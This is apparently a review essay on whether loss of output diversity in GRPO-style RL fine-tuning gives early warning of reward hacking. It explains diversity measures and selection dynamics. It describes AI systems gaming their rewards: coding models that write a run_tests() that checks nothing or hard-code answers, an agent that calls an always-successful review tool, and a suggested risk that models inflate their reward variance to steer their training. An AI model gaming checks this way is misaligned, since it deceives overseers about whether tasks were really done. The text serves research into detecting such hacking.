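# Loss of diversity as an early warning of reward hacking in RL fine-tuning

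## Reward hacking, RL fine-tuning and the diversity hypothesis

Reinforcement learning (RL) fine-tuning is a late stage in training language models and image generators. The model produces many outputs for each prompt, an automatic scorer scores each one, and an optimiser adjusts the model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Over hundreds or thousands of steps, the model gets better at whatever the scorer measures. Its outputs also tend to become more alike, and sometimes the model learns to raise its score without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking.

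The diversity hypothesis links these two side effects by proposing that outputs, or their scores, become less varied before a model settles on exploiting a flaw in its reward. If so, someone monitoring the spread could stop the run or fix the reward in time. The hypothesis draws on an analogy with genetic algorithms, a family of search methods in which a population that becomes uniform too early is a familiar sign of trouble.

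### Proxy reward, true reward and reward hacking

Designers usually want something they cannot easily measure on millions of outputs, such as code that works in every case or a picture that a person would find well made. Training therefore maximises a proxy reward, such as a reward model's rating or a test suite's pass mark. The true reward is how well an output does what the designers wanted, which usually only separate checks reveal. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, traces the gap between the two to Goodhart's law, the rule that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Early in training, a high proxy reward mostly goes with real quality. Strong optimisation then pushes the model toward outputs that were rare in the scorer's training data, where a high score is no longer a reliable sign of quality.

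Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward through a flaw in it while the true reward stalls or falls. An exploit is a particular behaviour that earns proxy reward this way. A stricter definition of reward hacking, which Wang and colleagues take from Skalse and others, requires the true reward to fall.

In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) trained small Qwen3 language models on programming problems from LeetCode. The prompt said that a function named run_tests() would evaluate the solution, but did not show that function. A model could therefore write its own run_tests() that checked nothing, and the environment would run it. The reward was 0.5 for code that compiled plus 3 for code that passed either the real tests or the model's own run_tests(), so a program that solved nothing could earn the full 3.5. A second version of the environment showed some example tests in the prompt,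 which encouraged the cruder exploit of hard-coding answers. One sampled answer to a grid-colouring problem returned stored numbers for three grid sizes and zero for every other size.

Deng and colleagues labelled a rollout with a rigged test function as a hack even if its program worked. Their hacking rate therefore measures behaviour and can rise before the true reward falls.

Reward hacking also occurs in image generators. Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, fine-tuned a generator called Janus-Pro with several scorers. Training on HPS, a scorer built from human preferences between images, produced garish, over-saturated pictures. Under every scorer they tried, the images also showed defects such as duplicated limbs, warped tennis rackets and, in one case, a human body merged with a bear's head. Part of the reason is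 that at least two of the scorers often did not register such defects, and so put no pressure on the model to avoid them. The researchers tested this on 202 pairs of images, one with defects and one without. HPS gave the clean image the higher score in 108 pairs, barely better than chance, and an object detector used as another scorer gave both images the same score in 143 pairs.

### One step of GRPO

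Much of the evidence on diversity comes from runs with Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it as a cheaper relative of PPO, an RL algorithm that trains a second network to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO takes its expectation from the samples themselves. One step goes like this:

1. The current model generates a group of outputs, or rollouts, for one prompt. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 per question; Deng and colleagues used between 16 and 64.
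2. The scorer gives each rollout a reward.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward from each rollout's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the rollout's advantage.
4. The optimiser changes the model's parameters so that rollouts with positive advantages become more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. A clipping rule removes the incentive to move any token's probability too far in one update.
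5. If the run uses a KL penalty, the optimiser also pays a cost for drifting away from a reference model.

Suppose the coding environment above yields a group of eight programs: one correct solution, one exploit that replaces run_tests(), and six that compile but fail. The rewards are 3.5, 3.5 and six times 0.5, with a mean of 1.25 and a standard deviation of about 1.30. Each failure gets an advantage of −0.58, while the correct solution and the exploit each get +1.73, so the update reinforces both with the same weight.

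Now suppose all eight rollouts earn 3.5. Every advantage is then zero, and the group gives no reward-driven learning signal, whether all eight solved the problem or all eight cheated. A group of eight failures also gives no signal. Such zero-variance groups are common even where nobody suspects hacking. *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (He, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that 28 to 45% of training batches in its mathematics runs lost their signal this way.

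The KL penalty is based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The optimiser maximises reward minus β times the divergence between the model and its reference, which is usually the model before RL. *DeepSeekMath* set β to 0.04, while He et al. set it to 0, which they describe as standard practice. The penalty holds the model near the more varied outputs of the reference, but it does not remove the cause of the narrowing, which *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) identifies as the goal of maximising expected reward. The same loss of diversity is therefore more surprising under a strong penalty than with β at 0.

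The procedure also works for image generation, with one change. Many modern image generators follow a fixed path from a given starting noise to an image, which leaves little to compare within a group. *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adds randomness along the path, so that one prompt yields a varied group of images to score and rank.

### The comparison with genetic algorithms

A genetic algorithm searches for a solution by imitating breeding. It keeps a population of candidates, scores each one's fitness, copies the fitter ones more often, and alters the copies by random mutation or by mixing two parents. Over generations, the population becomes fitter and more uniform. If it becomes uniform before it has found a good solution, practitioners call this premature convergence.

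GRPO can be described in evolutionary terms, with the rollouts as the population, reward as fitness and the update as selection. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) formalize this analogy. They sort a model's outputs into recurring types and derive equations like those biologists use for natural selection, in which a type's share grows or shrinks depending on whether its fitness is above or below average. *Evolving Language Models without Labels* (2025) bases a training method on the idea, using a majority vote among the model's answers for selection and a reward for novel reasoning to maintain variation.

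But the rollouts all come from one model and are not separate lineages. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) contrasts GRPO with evolution strategies, which try out many slightly altered copies of a model at once. The number of copies and the number of GRPO rollouts play similar roles in estimating the update, but GRPO maintains a single model throughout. After each update, GRPO samples a new group of rollouts, which do not descend from the previous ones. The update changes parameters that all outputs share, so rewarding an exploit on one prompt can make it more likely on quite different prompts, an effect that Deng and colleagues built into their simulator of hacking.

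A group is also a small sample of what the model might do. An exploit with a probability of one in a thousand appears in about 1.6% of groups of 16 and about 6% of groups of 64, so the spread within a group mostly reflects common behaviour. A larger group is more likely to contain the first instances of an exploit, which the update then amplifies. This may explain why hacking took over sooner when Deng and colleagues increased the number of rollouts per prompt. In a genetic algorithm, by contrast, enlarging the population is a standard protection against premature convergence. The analogy with genetic algorithms can suggest questions about GRPO, but remedies taken from it need to be tested again in GRPO.

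### Convergence and training collapse

RL fine-tuning also reduces the diversity of outputs when it goes well. In Rad and colleagues' equations, training with an error-free checker eliminates wrong answers, and then the type of correct answer that was most common at the start crowds out the others. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows something similar in very small models whose reward marks each output as valid or invalid. With a weak KL penalty, the share of outputs that were truly valid averaged 99.6% across eight starting models, while entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the outputs are, fell toward zero.

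Training collapse is a separate event in which the proxy reward itself falls, often within a short stretch of training. Reward hacking is one of several possible causes. *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) finds that small numerical differences between the software that generates rollouts and the software that trains on them can be a significant trigger on their own. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) reports both collapse and reward hacking in one project. Training collapsed quickly when examples shared long opening passages, and the developers fixed this by using only one turn from each episode. They countered reward hacking aimed at the AI judge by tying part of the reward to a rule-based check of correctness.

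| Event | Proxy reward | True reward | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary convergence | Rises, then levels off | Rises, then levels off | Usually falls |
| Reward hacking | Rises | Stalls or falls | Often falls as one exploit spreads |
| Training collapse | Falls | Usually falls | May fall or become unstable beforehand |

Hacking can also come before a collapse. Hong and colleagues plotted only the first 1,200 steps of their HPS run because its metrics began to collapse soon afterwards. Someone who looked at that run late would have found the collapse and might have missed the hacking.

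### Three claims inside the hypothesis

It helps to split the hypothesis into three claims, since evidence for one is easily taken as evidence for all.

Precedence is the claim that diversity falls before hacking onset, the step at which a run first meets some stated criterion for hacking. Deng and colleagues use the first step at which at least half of the rollouts hack. The closest earlier work is *RAGEN* (2025), a study of language-model agents that describes reward standard deviation and entropy as "early warning signals". In one of its runs, on a simple choice task, the standard deviation reached its lowest point around step 70 and the average reward peaked around step 120. The signal came about 50 steps early, but it preceded a decline in the proxy reward, whereas the proxy reward rises during hacking.

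The causal order looks reversed in at least one case. *Learning to Present* (2026) attributes a loss of diversity to reward hacking in an agent trained to make slide decks, using GRPO with no KL penalty. A tool meant for reviewing the deck always reported success, and the agent ended up calling almost nothing else. If this order is typical, a diversity monitor can detect an exploit as it spreads but not predict it, which could still be useful. The developers also mistook high reward variance at step 300 for healthy variety, when it came from behaviour left over from the original model.

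It is also impossible to test whether diversity loss precedes reward hacking if hacking is defined to include diversity loss. In *Flow-GRPO*, Liu and colleagues count a rise in reward at the expense of image quality or diversity as reward hacking. When they trained on a human-preference scorer without a KL penalty, the quality metrics held up but different random seeds gave nearly identical pictures, and they classed this as hacking. In *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models*, Liu, He and Li (2026) treat diversity loss and reward hacking as separate problems, and the question of which comes first makes sense only if they are separate.

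Specificity is the claim that diversity falls more in runs that hack than in runs that do not. This seems to be the harder claim to establish, because successful runs also lose much of their diversity. A fair test needs two sets of runs that share the same starting model, prompts and settings, with the loophole open in one set and closed in the other. If diversity falls similarly in both sets, a warning based on it will also flag healthy runs, however early it comes.

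The final claim, correction, is that restoring diversity prevents or reduces hacking. *GARDO* (2025) provides some support for this in image generation. Its method adjusts the advantages to favour varied images, which raised a diversity score from 19.98 to 24.95 on one benchmark. The full method also did better than plain GRPO on metrics outside the training reward. However, it also changes how the KL penalty works, so that comparison does not show that diversity alone caused the improvement.

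Correction is logically independent of the other two claims. Diversity might fall early, and fall further in hacking runs, but only as a symptom, in which case restoring it would leave the exploit in place. A novelty bonus might also keep an exploit from taking over even in runs where diversity would have given no warning.

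## How diversity in a batch is measured

At least seven quantities that a training run can log go by the name of diversity, and they often disagree. An invented example shows why. A prompt asks for a program that adds up the whole numbers from 1 to n. A program earns 1 if it passes the tests and 0 if it fails, and it can cheat by supplying its own run_tests(), as in Deng and colleagues' environment. Here are three groups of eight rollouts that a model might produce:

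- **Group A** is mixed. Three programs use a working loop, one uses the formula n(n+1)/2, one calls itself recursively, and one replaces run_tests() and solves nothing. These six pass. A loop that stops one number short and a formula with a wrong sign both fail.
- **Group B** has identical rewards but different strategies. All eight programs pass: two loops, two formulas, two recursive programs and two that call Python's built-in sum.
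- **Group C** has different wording but one strategy. All eight programs are working loops that differ only in their variable names.

To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that in each case the model can write only these eight programs, all equally likely and all 30 tokens long.

| Measure | Group A | Group B | Group C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward spread (standard deviation) | 0.43 | 0 | 0 |
| Zero-variance group? | No | Yes | Yes |
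| Policy entropy per token | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Entropy over whole outputs | 2.08 | 2.08 | 2.08 |
| Mean embedding distance | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.10 |
| Effective number of strategies among passing programs | 3.46 | 4 | 1 |
| pass@1 and pass@2 | 0.75 and 0.96 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 |

### Reward spread and zero-variance groups

Reward spread is the standard deviation of the rewards r₁ to r_G in a group of size G with mean r̄:

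spread = √[ (1/G) × Σ (rᵢ − r̄)² ]

GRPO already computes the standard deviation of rewards in each group to get its advantages, so logging it requires no extra computation. When rewards are only 0 or 1, the formula reduces to √(p(1−p)), where p is the share of rollouts that pass. The spread then contains no information beyond the pass rate, and a group with two passes gets the same 0.43 as group A with six. The exploit in group A counts as a pass. In a game with random moves, luck can also widen the spread, because two equally good rollouts can earn different rewards.

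He and colleagues measure a whole batch by what they call the advantage collapse rate, the share of groups whose reward spread falls below a threshold, typically 0.000001. A batch made up of groups A, B and C has a rate of two thirds. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SCOPE-RL*, log the complement, the share of prompts whose rewards vary. Hu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator*, instead measure the share of individual rollouts with an advantage within 0.01 of zero. That share rose from 14% to 48% as they trained an agent to operate phone apps.

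The collapse rate counts both groups whose answers are all wrong and groups whose answers are all correct. In one of He and colleagues' models, 24.8% of groups were all wrong and 15.2% were all correct. They also found that the average rate over the first 100 steps explained 62% of the variance in final accuracy across 245 runs, but those runs differed in model size, problem difficulty and group size. A weak model on hard problems would have many all-wrong groups and a poor final score whatever happened during training, so the correlation is weaker evidence than it first appears that the rate could serve as an alarm within a single run.

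### Entropy per token and over whole outputs

Before it writes each token (a word or piece of a word), a language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The entropy of that distribution is −Σ p(v) log p(v), summed over all tokens v. Using natural logarithms, it is zero if one token has probability 1 and 0.69 if two tokens each have probability 0.5. Policy entropy is the average of this entropy over all positions in the sampled outputs. Measuring it takes little extra compute because the model already computes these probabilities to generate text.

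An even split between the variable names "total" and "result" adds 0.69 to the entropy, and so does an even split between starting a loop and returning a formula, so all three groups have the same policy entropy. *DyJR* (2026) also points out that token entropy for database queries cannot distinguish a change of reasoning method from a change of words.

Training can change how token entropy relates to semantic diversity. *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (2026) found that a given increase in token entropy was associated with an increase in semantic diversity nearly three times as large in fine-tuned models as in models without fine-tuning. The same token entropy before and after fine-tuning may therefore correspond to different levels of semantic diversity.

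Entropy over whole outputs applies the formula to complete answers:

H(Y|x) = −Σ π(y|x) log π(y|x)

where π(y|x) is the probability that the model gives answer y to prompt x. With eight equally likely programs it is log 8, or 2.08. Spread over 30 tokens, that gives the 0.07 in the row above. Real models can write far too many answers to list, so in practice one averages −log π(y|x) over sampled answers. Long outputs tend to score higher simply because they contain more choices.

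Fu, Lin and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Illusion of Diversity* that wrong answers vastly outnumber right ones, so high entropy may only mean that a model is wrong in many ways. Their "effective entropy" sums only the terms for answers that the checker accepts. Group A then scores 1.56, but groups B and C both still score 2.08. A sixth of group A's score comes from the exploit, because the checker accepts it too. The measure also rises when a model gets more answers right, even if those answers are no more varied, so Fu and colleagues measure variety of strategy separately.

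### Distance between embeddings

An encoder turns a text or image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar items get similar numbers. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) measures the diversity of a group as the average cosine distance over all pairs of rollouts:

D = 2/(G(G−1)) × Σ [1 − cos(eᵢ, eⱼ)], summed over pairs i < j

A group of eight has 28 pairs. The figures in the table assume an unusually good encoder that places programs 0.1 apart if they share a strategy and 0.4 apart if they do not. A general-purpose text encoder might place programs just as far apart because their vocabulary differs, which would make group C look more diverse than it is. Each rollout requires one pass through a fairly small extra model.

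For images, a common choice is the encoder DreamSim. Its developers combined three existing encoders and tuned the result on human judgements of similarity. *Beyond the Dirac Delta* (2026) uses DreamSim instead of the compressed image code inside most modern image generators, because its distances are closer to how people see similarity. Each image's diversity score is its average distance to the rest of its group.

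Papers report DreamSim diversity on different scales, which makes their figures easy to miscompare. *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* (2026) takes one minus the average cosine similarity, while *Beyond the Dirac Delta* averages squared distances. If the embeddings have length one, the squared-distance figure is twice the cosine figure for the same images.

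### Counting strategies

A more direct approach is to sort answers by strategy and count the strategies. A plain count treats a strategy used once like one used fifty times, so researchers often report an effective number instead:

N = exp(−Σ q_z log q_z)

where q_z is the share of answers that use strategy z. Four equally common strategies give 4, as in group B. The six passing programs in group A also fall into four strategies, but half of them are loops, so the effective number is 3.46. If a reviewer first removes the exploit, it drops to 2.59. An exploit that has just appeared therefore raises this measure unless someone checks how each answer earned its reward.

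Sorting solutions by strategy is difficult. Fu and colleagues removed the final answers from mathematical solutions, embedded the remaining reasoning and automatically grouped solutions with similar embeddings. They set the grouping threshold using 600 pairs of solutions that two mathematicians had labelled as using the same or different strategies. On separate test pairs, the method found 84% of the pairs that shared a strategy, and 88% of the pairs it classified as sharing one did.

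They then compared two trained models on 441 problems, using exactly eight correct solutions per problem from each, because a model with more correct solutions would otherwise tend to show more strategies. Ordinary GRPO averaged 1.97 effective strategies, with 68% of solutions in the largest cluster. A version trained to raise effective entropy averaged 2.24, with 61% in the largest cluster, so it still mostly used one approach per problem.

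A language model can also do the sorting, but it takes more compute. *BODHI* (2026) sampled 128 continuations from each of 200 points in reasoning traces, 25,600 in all, and used a 120-billion-parameter model to group them by meaning. This is feasible at a few checkpoints, but doing it at every training step would require a lot of compute.

### pass@k

pass@k is the chance that at least one of k samples succeeds. If c of n samples succeed, the usual estimate is

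pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the chance that all k chosen samples are failures. In group A, only one of the 28 possible pairs consists of two failures, so pass@2 is 27/28, or 0.96. If the exploit counted as a failure, pass@2 would be 0.89.

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville, 2026) treats the slope of pass@k as "functional diversity", on the reasoning that if extra samples keep solving new problems, the model must be trying different things. The slope is flat in groups B and C because everything already passes. It can also be steep when the model is only guessing. On multiple-choice questions with four options, pure guessing gives a pass@16 of 99%. Pass@k also requires many samples per problem, often more than training generates.

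### How far the measures disagree in real runs

Yu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, made the most systematic comparison of entropy with performance. They start by splitting the entropy over whole outputs into three parts:

H(Y) = H(R) + p₊ H(Y | success) + p₋ H(Y | failure)

Here p₊ and p₋ are the chances of success and failure, and H(R) is the uncertainty about which will happen. In group A, the total entropy of 2.08 splits into 0.56 for that uncertainty, 1.34 for variety among passing programs and 0.17 for variety among failures. The variety among successes splits again, into differences between strategies and differences in how the same strategy is carried out. This second split includes only answers whose reasoning a judge model also accepts, and a reviewer would use the same filter to remove the exploit from group A. The same fall in total entropy can therefore mean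 that a model has stopped making errors, settled on one style of writing or lost a valid strategy.

One study trained Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B on the same 8,000 mathematics problems, using GRPO and five variants, some of which try to preserve entropy. Higher entropy did not consistently go with better results. On the smaller model, Clip-Cov had the best average accuracy but ended with some of the lowest entropy. On the larger model, KL-Cov, which preserves more entropy late in training, did best. Clip-Cov broke down on that model, and its accuracy on one benchmark fell from 60.8% to 0.2% within 400 steps as its answers ran to the length limit.

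Some of this disorder is probably noise, since each objective had only one run per model and two of the five benchmarks have 30 questions each. The results for GTPO, another of the variants, are harder to attribute to noise. GTPO drove token entropy close to zero early in training, yet its models scored 61.0% and 71.0% on the MATH500 benchmark, against 63.8% and 71.8% for GRPO.

GTPO kept the smallest share of the starting model's effective strategies, 83.7% on the smaller model and 85.9% on the larger. It also had the lowest pass@64, at 85.6% and 89.6%, below both untrained models. Judged only by single-answer accuracy, the entropy loss would have seemed nearly harmless. Across objectives, models that kept more strategies also tended to have a higher pass@64, but Yu and colleagues call this link exploratory because it rests on five or six points per model size.

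They also found that failed answers had higher token entropy than successful ones. This held for all 12 trained models even when they compared answers to the same questions, and the difference was statistically clear for 10. Average token entropy can therefore fall because a model fails less. Suppose successful answers average 0.2 and failed ones 0.4. If the pass rate rises from 50% to 80%, the overall average falls from 0.30 to 0.24 although neither kind of answer has become less varied.

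Nicolicioiu and colleagues found two cases in which token entropy disagreed with other measures of diversity. In a path-finding task, adding a bonus for variety to GRPO made a model explore more kinds of route, but its token entropy was indistinguishable from that of a model trained with ordinary GRPO. On science questions, they compared GRPO with self-distillation, in which a model learns to imitate its own predictions after seeing a correct answer. The self-distilled models had higher token entropy but lower pass@16 (78.7% against 83.6% for GRPO with Qwen3-8B). Because the questions were multiple-choice, guessing may explain part of GRPO's advantage.

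### Template collapse

All the measures so far look at variety among answers to one prompt. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, the successor to the first RAGEN study, describe a failure that such measures miss. An agent solving box-pushing puzzles might write "I should study the board and move toward the target" in dozens of phrasings, whatever the board looks like. Its reasoning varies within each prompt but hardly depends on the prompt. They call this template collapse and express it with a standard identity:

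H(Z) = I(X;Z) + H(Z|X)

Z is the reasoning, and X is the prompt plus everything so far in the episode. The conditional entropy H(Z|X) measures how varied the reasoning is for a given prompt. The mutual information I(X;Z) measures how much the reasoning reveals about which prompt produced it. In template collapse, conditional entropy stays high while mutual information falls toward zero.

Exact mutual information is out of reach for long texts, so *RAGEN-2* estimates it by a matching test:

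1. Take P prompts from the batch, with G pieces of reasoning for each.
2. Compute how probable the model finds each piece of reasoning under its own prompt and under every other prompt in the batch.
3. Count how often the true prompt gives the highest probability. If the reasoning ignores the prompt, this falls to 1/P, or 1.56% with 64 prompts.

A finer version of the test takes the log-probability of the reasoning under its true prompt, subtracts the log of its average probability across all prompts, and divides by the length of the reasoning. The result is near zero if the reasoning fits every prompt equally well. The test needs no second model, but the number of scores grows with the square of the number of prompts.

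In the training runs, the matching score fell well before task success did, while conditional entropy stayed high. Across runs with different settings, the best mutual-information measure had a Spearman correlation of 0.39 with task success, compared with −0.11 to −0.14 for the entropy measures. A correlation of 0.39 is still modest for a monitoring measure.

In a separate comparison, reward variance, the square of reward spread, tracked how well the agent was doing far more than how varied its reasoning was. Its rank correlation was 0.63 with task reward but only −0.14 with conditional entropy. This is possibly because most groups fail entirely on hard tasks, so a better agent produces more groups with mixed results. On easy tasks the relation could reverse, because a better agent would produce more groups in which every rollout succeeds.

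Wang, Gui and colleagues attribute template collapse to low reward variance. When the task signal is weak, the KL penalty and any entropy bonus dominate the update, and they affect every prompt in the same way. To test this, the researchers trained separate agents on prompts from different quarters of the reward-variance range. The agent trained on the top quarter solved 21.1% of box-pushing puzzles and had a mutual-information score of 0.95, compared with 11.0% and 0.73 for the agent trained on the bottom quarter. Their entropy differed little, at 2.02 and 1.87 respectively. Training only on high-variance prompts improved average results for every model and algorithm the researchers tried, but they warn that a capable model could learn to inflate its reward variance to influence which prompts it is trained on.

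### Temperature, group size and prompt mix

Each measure also depends on settings that have nothing to do with what the model has learned.

Sampling temperature controls how strongly the sampler favours likely tokens. If a model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the entropy is 0.33 at temperature 1 but 0.07 at temperature 0.5. Logged entropy therefore depends on whether the software computes it before or after applying the temperature. Higher temperatures usually also increase embedding distance and the number of strategies in a sample, and they make uniform rewards less common. He et al. saw the advantage collapse rate fall from 0.46 at temperature 0.1 to 0.08 at temperature 1. Final accuracy was highest between 0.3 and 0.5, not at the temperature with the most varied rewards. A higher temperature can improve pass@k when k is large while lowering the quality of each attempt.

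Group size affects the share of zero-variance groups more than it affects the other measures. If each rollout passes with probability p, the chance that all G rollouts get the same reward is p^G + (1−p)^G. At a pass rate of 90%, that is 82% for groups of two and 43% for groups of eight. In He and colleagues' runs, increasing the group size from two to eight rollouts cut the collapse rate from 0.52 to 0.20. Larger samples also contain more strategies on average, so strategy counts are comparable only at equal sample sizes. Average token entropy, mean embedding distance and pass@k at a fixed k do not shift systematically with group size, although they are noisier in small groups.

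The prompt mix may be the easiest source of error to overlook. He and colleagues measured collapse rates above 0.45 on both very easy and very hard problems, and about 0.30 in between. A training schedule that moves to harder problems can therefore change reward spread even if the model doesn't change. It can also raise token entropy by adding failures. It changes pass@k too, as well as the number of strategies available, since some problems have only one sensible solution. Yu and colleagues avoided much of this by sampling the same 200 prompts at the start and at four later points in training. Any monitor that compares training steps needs a fixed prompt set like this, sampled at a fixed temperature.

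### Which measure could reveal an exploit

Reward spread and zero-variance groups cannot distinguish an exploit that earns full marks from a genuine solution. Token entropy can't either, because the same exploit can be worded in many ways. The best candidate in principle is the share of rewarded answers that fall in the largest strategy cluster, counted both within and across prompts. If passing programs for unrelated problems increasingly fall into one cluster, they may be using the same exploit.

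Even with this measure, someone still has to read the programs in the largest cluster to see whether they are exploits. If all eight programs in a group replaced run_tests() in different words, the group would have the same readings as group C in every row of the table, although group C contains only honest solutions. It is also uncertain how well automatic clustering would separate exploits from real solutions, since Fu et al. and Yu et al. tested their methods on mathematics problems rather than on known exploits.

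A monitor could use mutual information as a second check by applying it to the programs as well as the reasoning. A rigged run_tests() can be identical for every problem, so the match between programs and prompts should weaken as this hack spreads. The check would miss hard-coded answers, because they differ from one problem to the next.

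## How selection on reward removes diversity, and how an exploit spreads

RL fine-tuning narrows a model's outputs because those that score above average make up a larger share of the next round. An exploit spreads the same way, so we can work out when each diversity measure should rise or fall. In a simple case, reward variance and the number of strategies both rise while the exploit is rare, and fall below their starting values only later, sometimes after most outputs use the exploit.

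### The selection equation

Suppose output i has probability πᵢ and earns reward rᵢ. One round of selection multiplies each probability by exp(ηrᵢ), where η is a small step size, and rescales the results to add up to 1:

πᵢ′ = πᵢ exp(ηrᵢ) / Σⱼ πⱼ exp(ηrⱼ)

*Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) models GRPO with an update of this form, using the advantage instead of the raw reward. Subtracting the group mean has no effect because the rescaling cancels it, but dividing by the group's standard deviation changes the speed. For rewards with two possible values, *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) shows that the expected GRPO update equals the ordinary gradient of expected reward multiplied by a factor. This factor depends only on the pass rate and the group size, so it is the same for an exploit and an honest solution.

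When η is small, each probability changes by about

Δπᵢ ≈ η πᵢ (rᵢ − m)

where m is the mean reward. Biologists call this the replicator equation. Multiplying by rᵢ and adding up over all outputs gives the change in the mean:

Δm ≈ η Σ πᵢ (rᵢ − m) rᵢ = η Var(r)

Mean reward therefore grows at a rate equal to the variance of reward, a version of the theorem that the geneticist Ronald Fisher published in 1930. If a model has two equally likely outputs that score 0 and 1, the variance is 0.25, and a step of 0.1 raises the mean from 0.5 to about 0.525. As low-scoring outputs disappear, the variance shrinks and the mean grows more slowly.

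The simple version of the theorem needs a fixed scorer because, as *The Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection* (2021) explains, mean fitness also changes when the fitness of each type changes. Selection also creates no new types. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) shows that without mutation, mean fitness rises only to the highest fitness in the original population.

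After t rounds, each probability is proportional to its starting value times exp(ηtr). *Beyond the Dirac Delta* gives the same expression for the best possible policy under a KL penalty of strength β, with 1/β in place of ηt. The penalty limits total selection, but the limit can be very loose. In this idealised setting, a β of 0.04 still allows the probability of an output that scores 1 to grow by a factor of e²⁵, or about 70 billion, relative to one that scores 0.

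### Traits that the reward does not mention

Fisher's theorem is a special case of the Price equation, which describes the change in the average of any trait. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derive it for language models:

ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E[ω Δs]

Here s is an output's score on the trait, T is the average score, and ω is the output's new probability divided by its old one. The first term is selection. The second, transmission, covers changes in a given output's score. It is zero for any trait that depends only on the text, such as whether a program replaces run_tests(). Setting s to the reward and ω to 1 + η(r − m) recovers Fisher's theorem.

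Soubki and colleagues tested the equation by training a small Qwen model on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each prompt included a hint about the answer, but the reward depended only on whether the model answered correctly. When the hints were right half the time, one run in three ended up following almost every wrong hint. When they were right 75% or 90% of the time, two in three did. When the model trained with less accurate hints, or none, wrong hints had almost no effect by the end. The covariances, added up over training, differed from the measured change by 0.016 on average.

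That close match doesn't show that the equation can predict training, because Soubki and colleagues computed ω from the model's probabilities after the update. They present the method as accounting, not as a forecast, and *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (2025) calls forms of the equation "simply notational descriptions for change". A forecast has to assume that ω follows reward, which can fail in a neural network because some behaviours respond to training more readily than others. According to *Steepest Paths First* (2026), a trait can even move in the opposite direction to its covariance with reward. In that study, damping the directions that respond most strongly removed 85 to 87% of the predicted growth in (log) answer length but preserved 87 to 96% of the predicted accuracy gain.

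### When entropy falls and when it rises

Taking −log π, an output's improbability, as the trait gives the change in entropy. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, state the result for a softmax policy, one that turns a list of scores (logits) into probabilities:

ΔH ≈ −η Cov(log π, A)

A is the advantage. If likely outputs have high advantages, the covariance is positive and entropy falls. If a rare output earns the reward, the covariance can be negative, in which case entropy rises.

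For example, if three programs have probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, entropy is 0.80. If only the first passes, one selection step with η = 0.5 lowers entropy to 0.64. If only the third passes, the same step raises it to 0.88. According to *On the Entropy Dynamics in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026), raising a single token's logit increases entropy exactly when the token's probability is below exp(−H), which is 0.45 here.

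Hao, Wang and colleagues (2025) report in *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* that entropy collapsed rapidly when they trained only on successful answers but stayed high when they trained only on failures. They point out that penalising a wrong token raises entropy if the token was likely and lowers it if it was rare.

The formula above describes natural policy gradient, an idealised method that produces the selection equation. Cui and colleagues show that ordinary gradient steps move an output's logit by ηπA instead of ηA. The extra factor of π favours outputs that are already common. If two correct answers earn the same reward and have probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1, the selection equation keeps their ratio at three to one, but ordinary gradient steps keep widening it. This is why the most common correct answer displaces the others in Rad and colleagues' equations.

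Limited sampling further reduces diversity. Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning*, prove that a correct answer is more likely to gain probability if it was more likely to begin with, because training can reinforce only the answers it samples. They also prove that if training had access to every correct answer, each would gain in proportion to its starting probability. They treat this as a second cause of collapse, but proportional gains leave the relative probabilities of correct answers unchanged, so the loss of diversity in their model must come from sampling.

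Clipping also affects diversity. With the usual upper limit of 1.2 on the probability ratio, a token with probability 0.5 can rise to 0.6 before clipping removes the incentive to raise it further, while a token at 0.01 can rise only to 0.012. Hao and colleagues found that clipping mostly affected low-probability tokens and that a higher upper limit slowed or even reversed the entropy loss. Clipping should also slow the early growth of a rare exploit. Chen and colleagues found that entropy changed even when rewards were random, although the covariance formula gives no change on average in that case. They attribute the change mainly to clipping.

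### How well the entropy formula fits

The evidence is mixed. In Cui and colleagues' run with Qwen2.5-7B, the covariance stayed positive throughout, and its curve closely resembled the entropy loss curve. Yu and colleagues compared successive checkpoints in 11 runs. The covariance approximation gave the right sign for the entropy change in 42 of 44 cases, with a median error of 12.7% in the size of the change.

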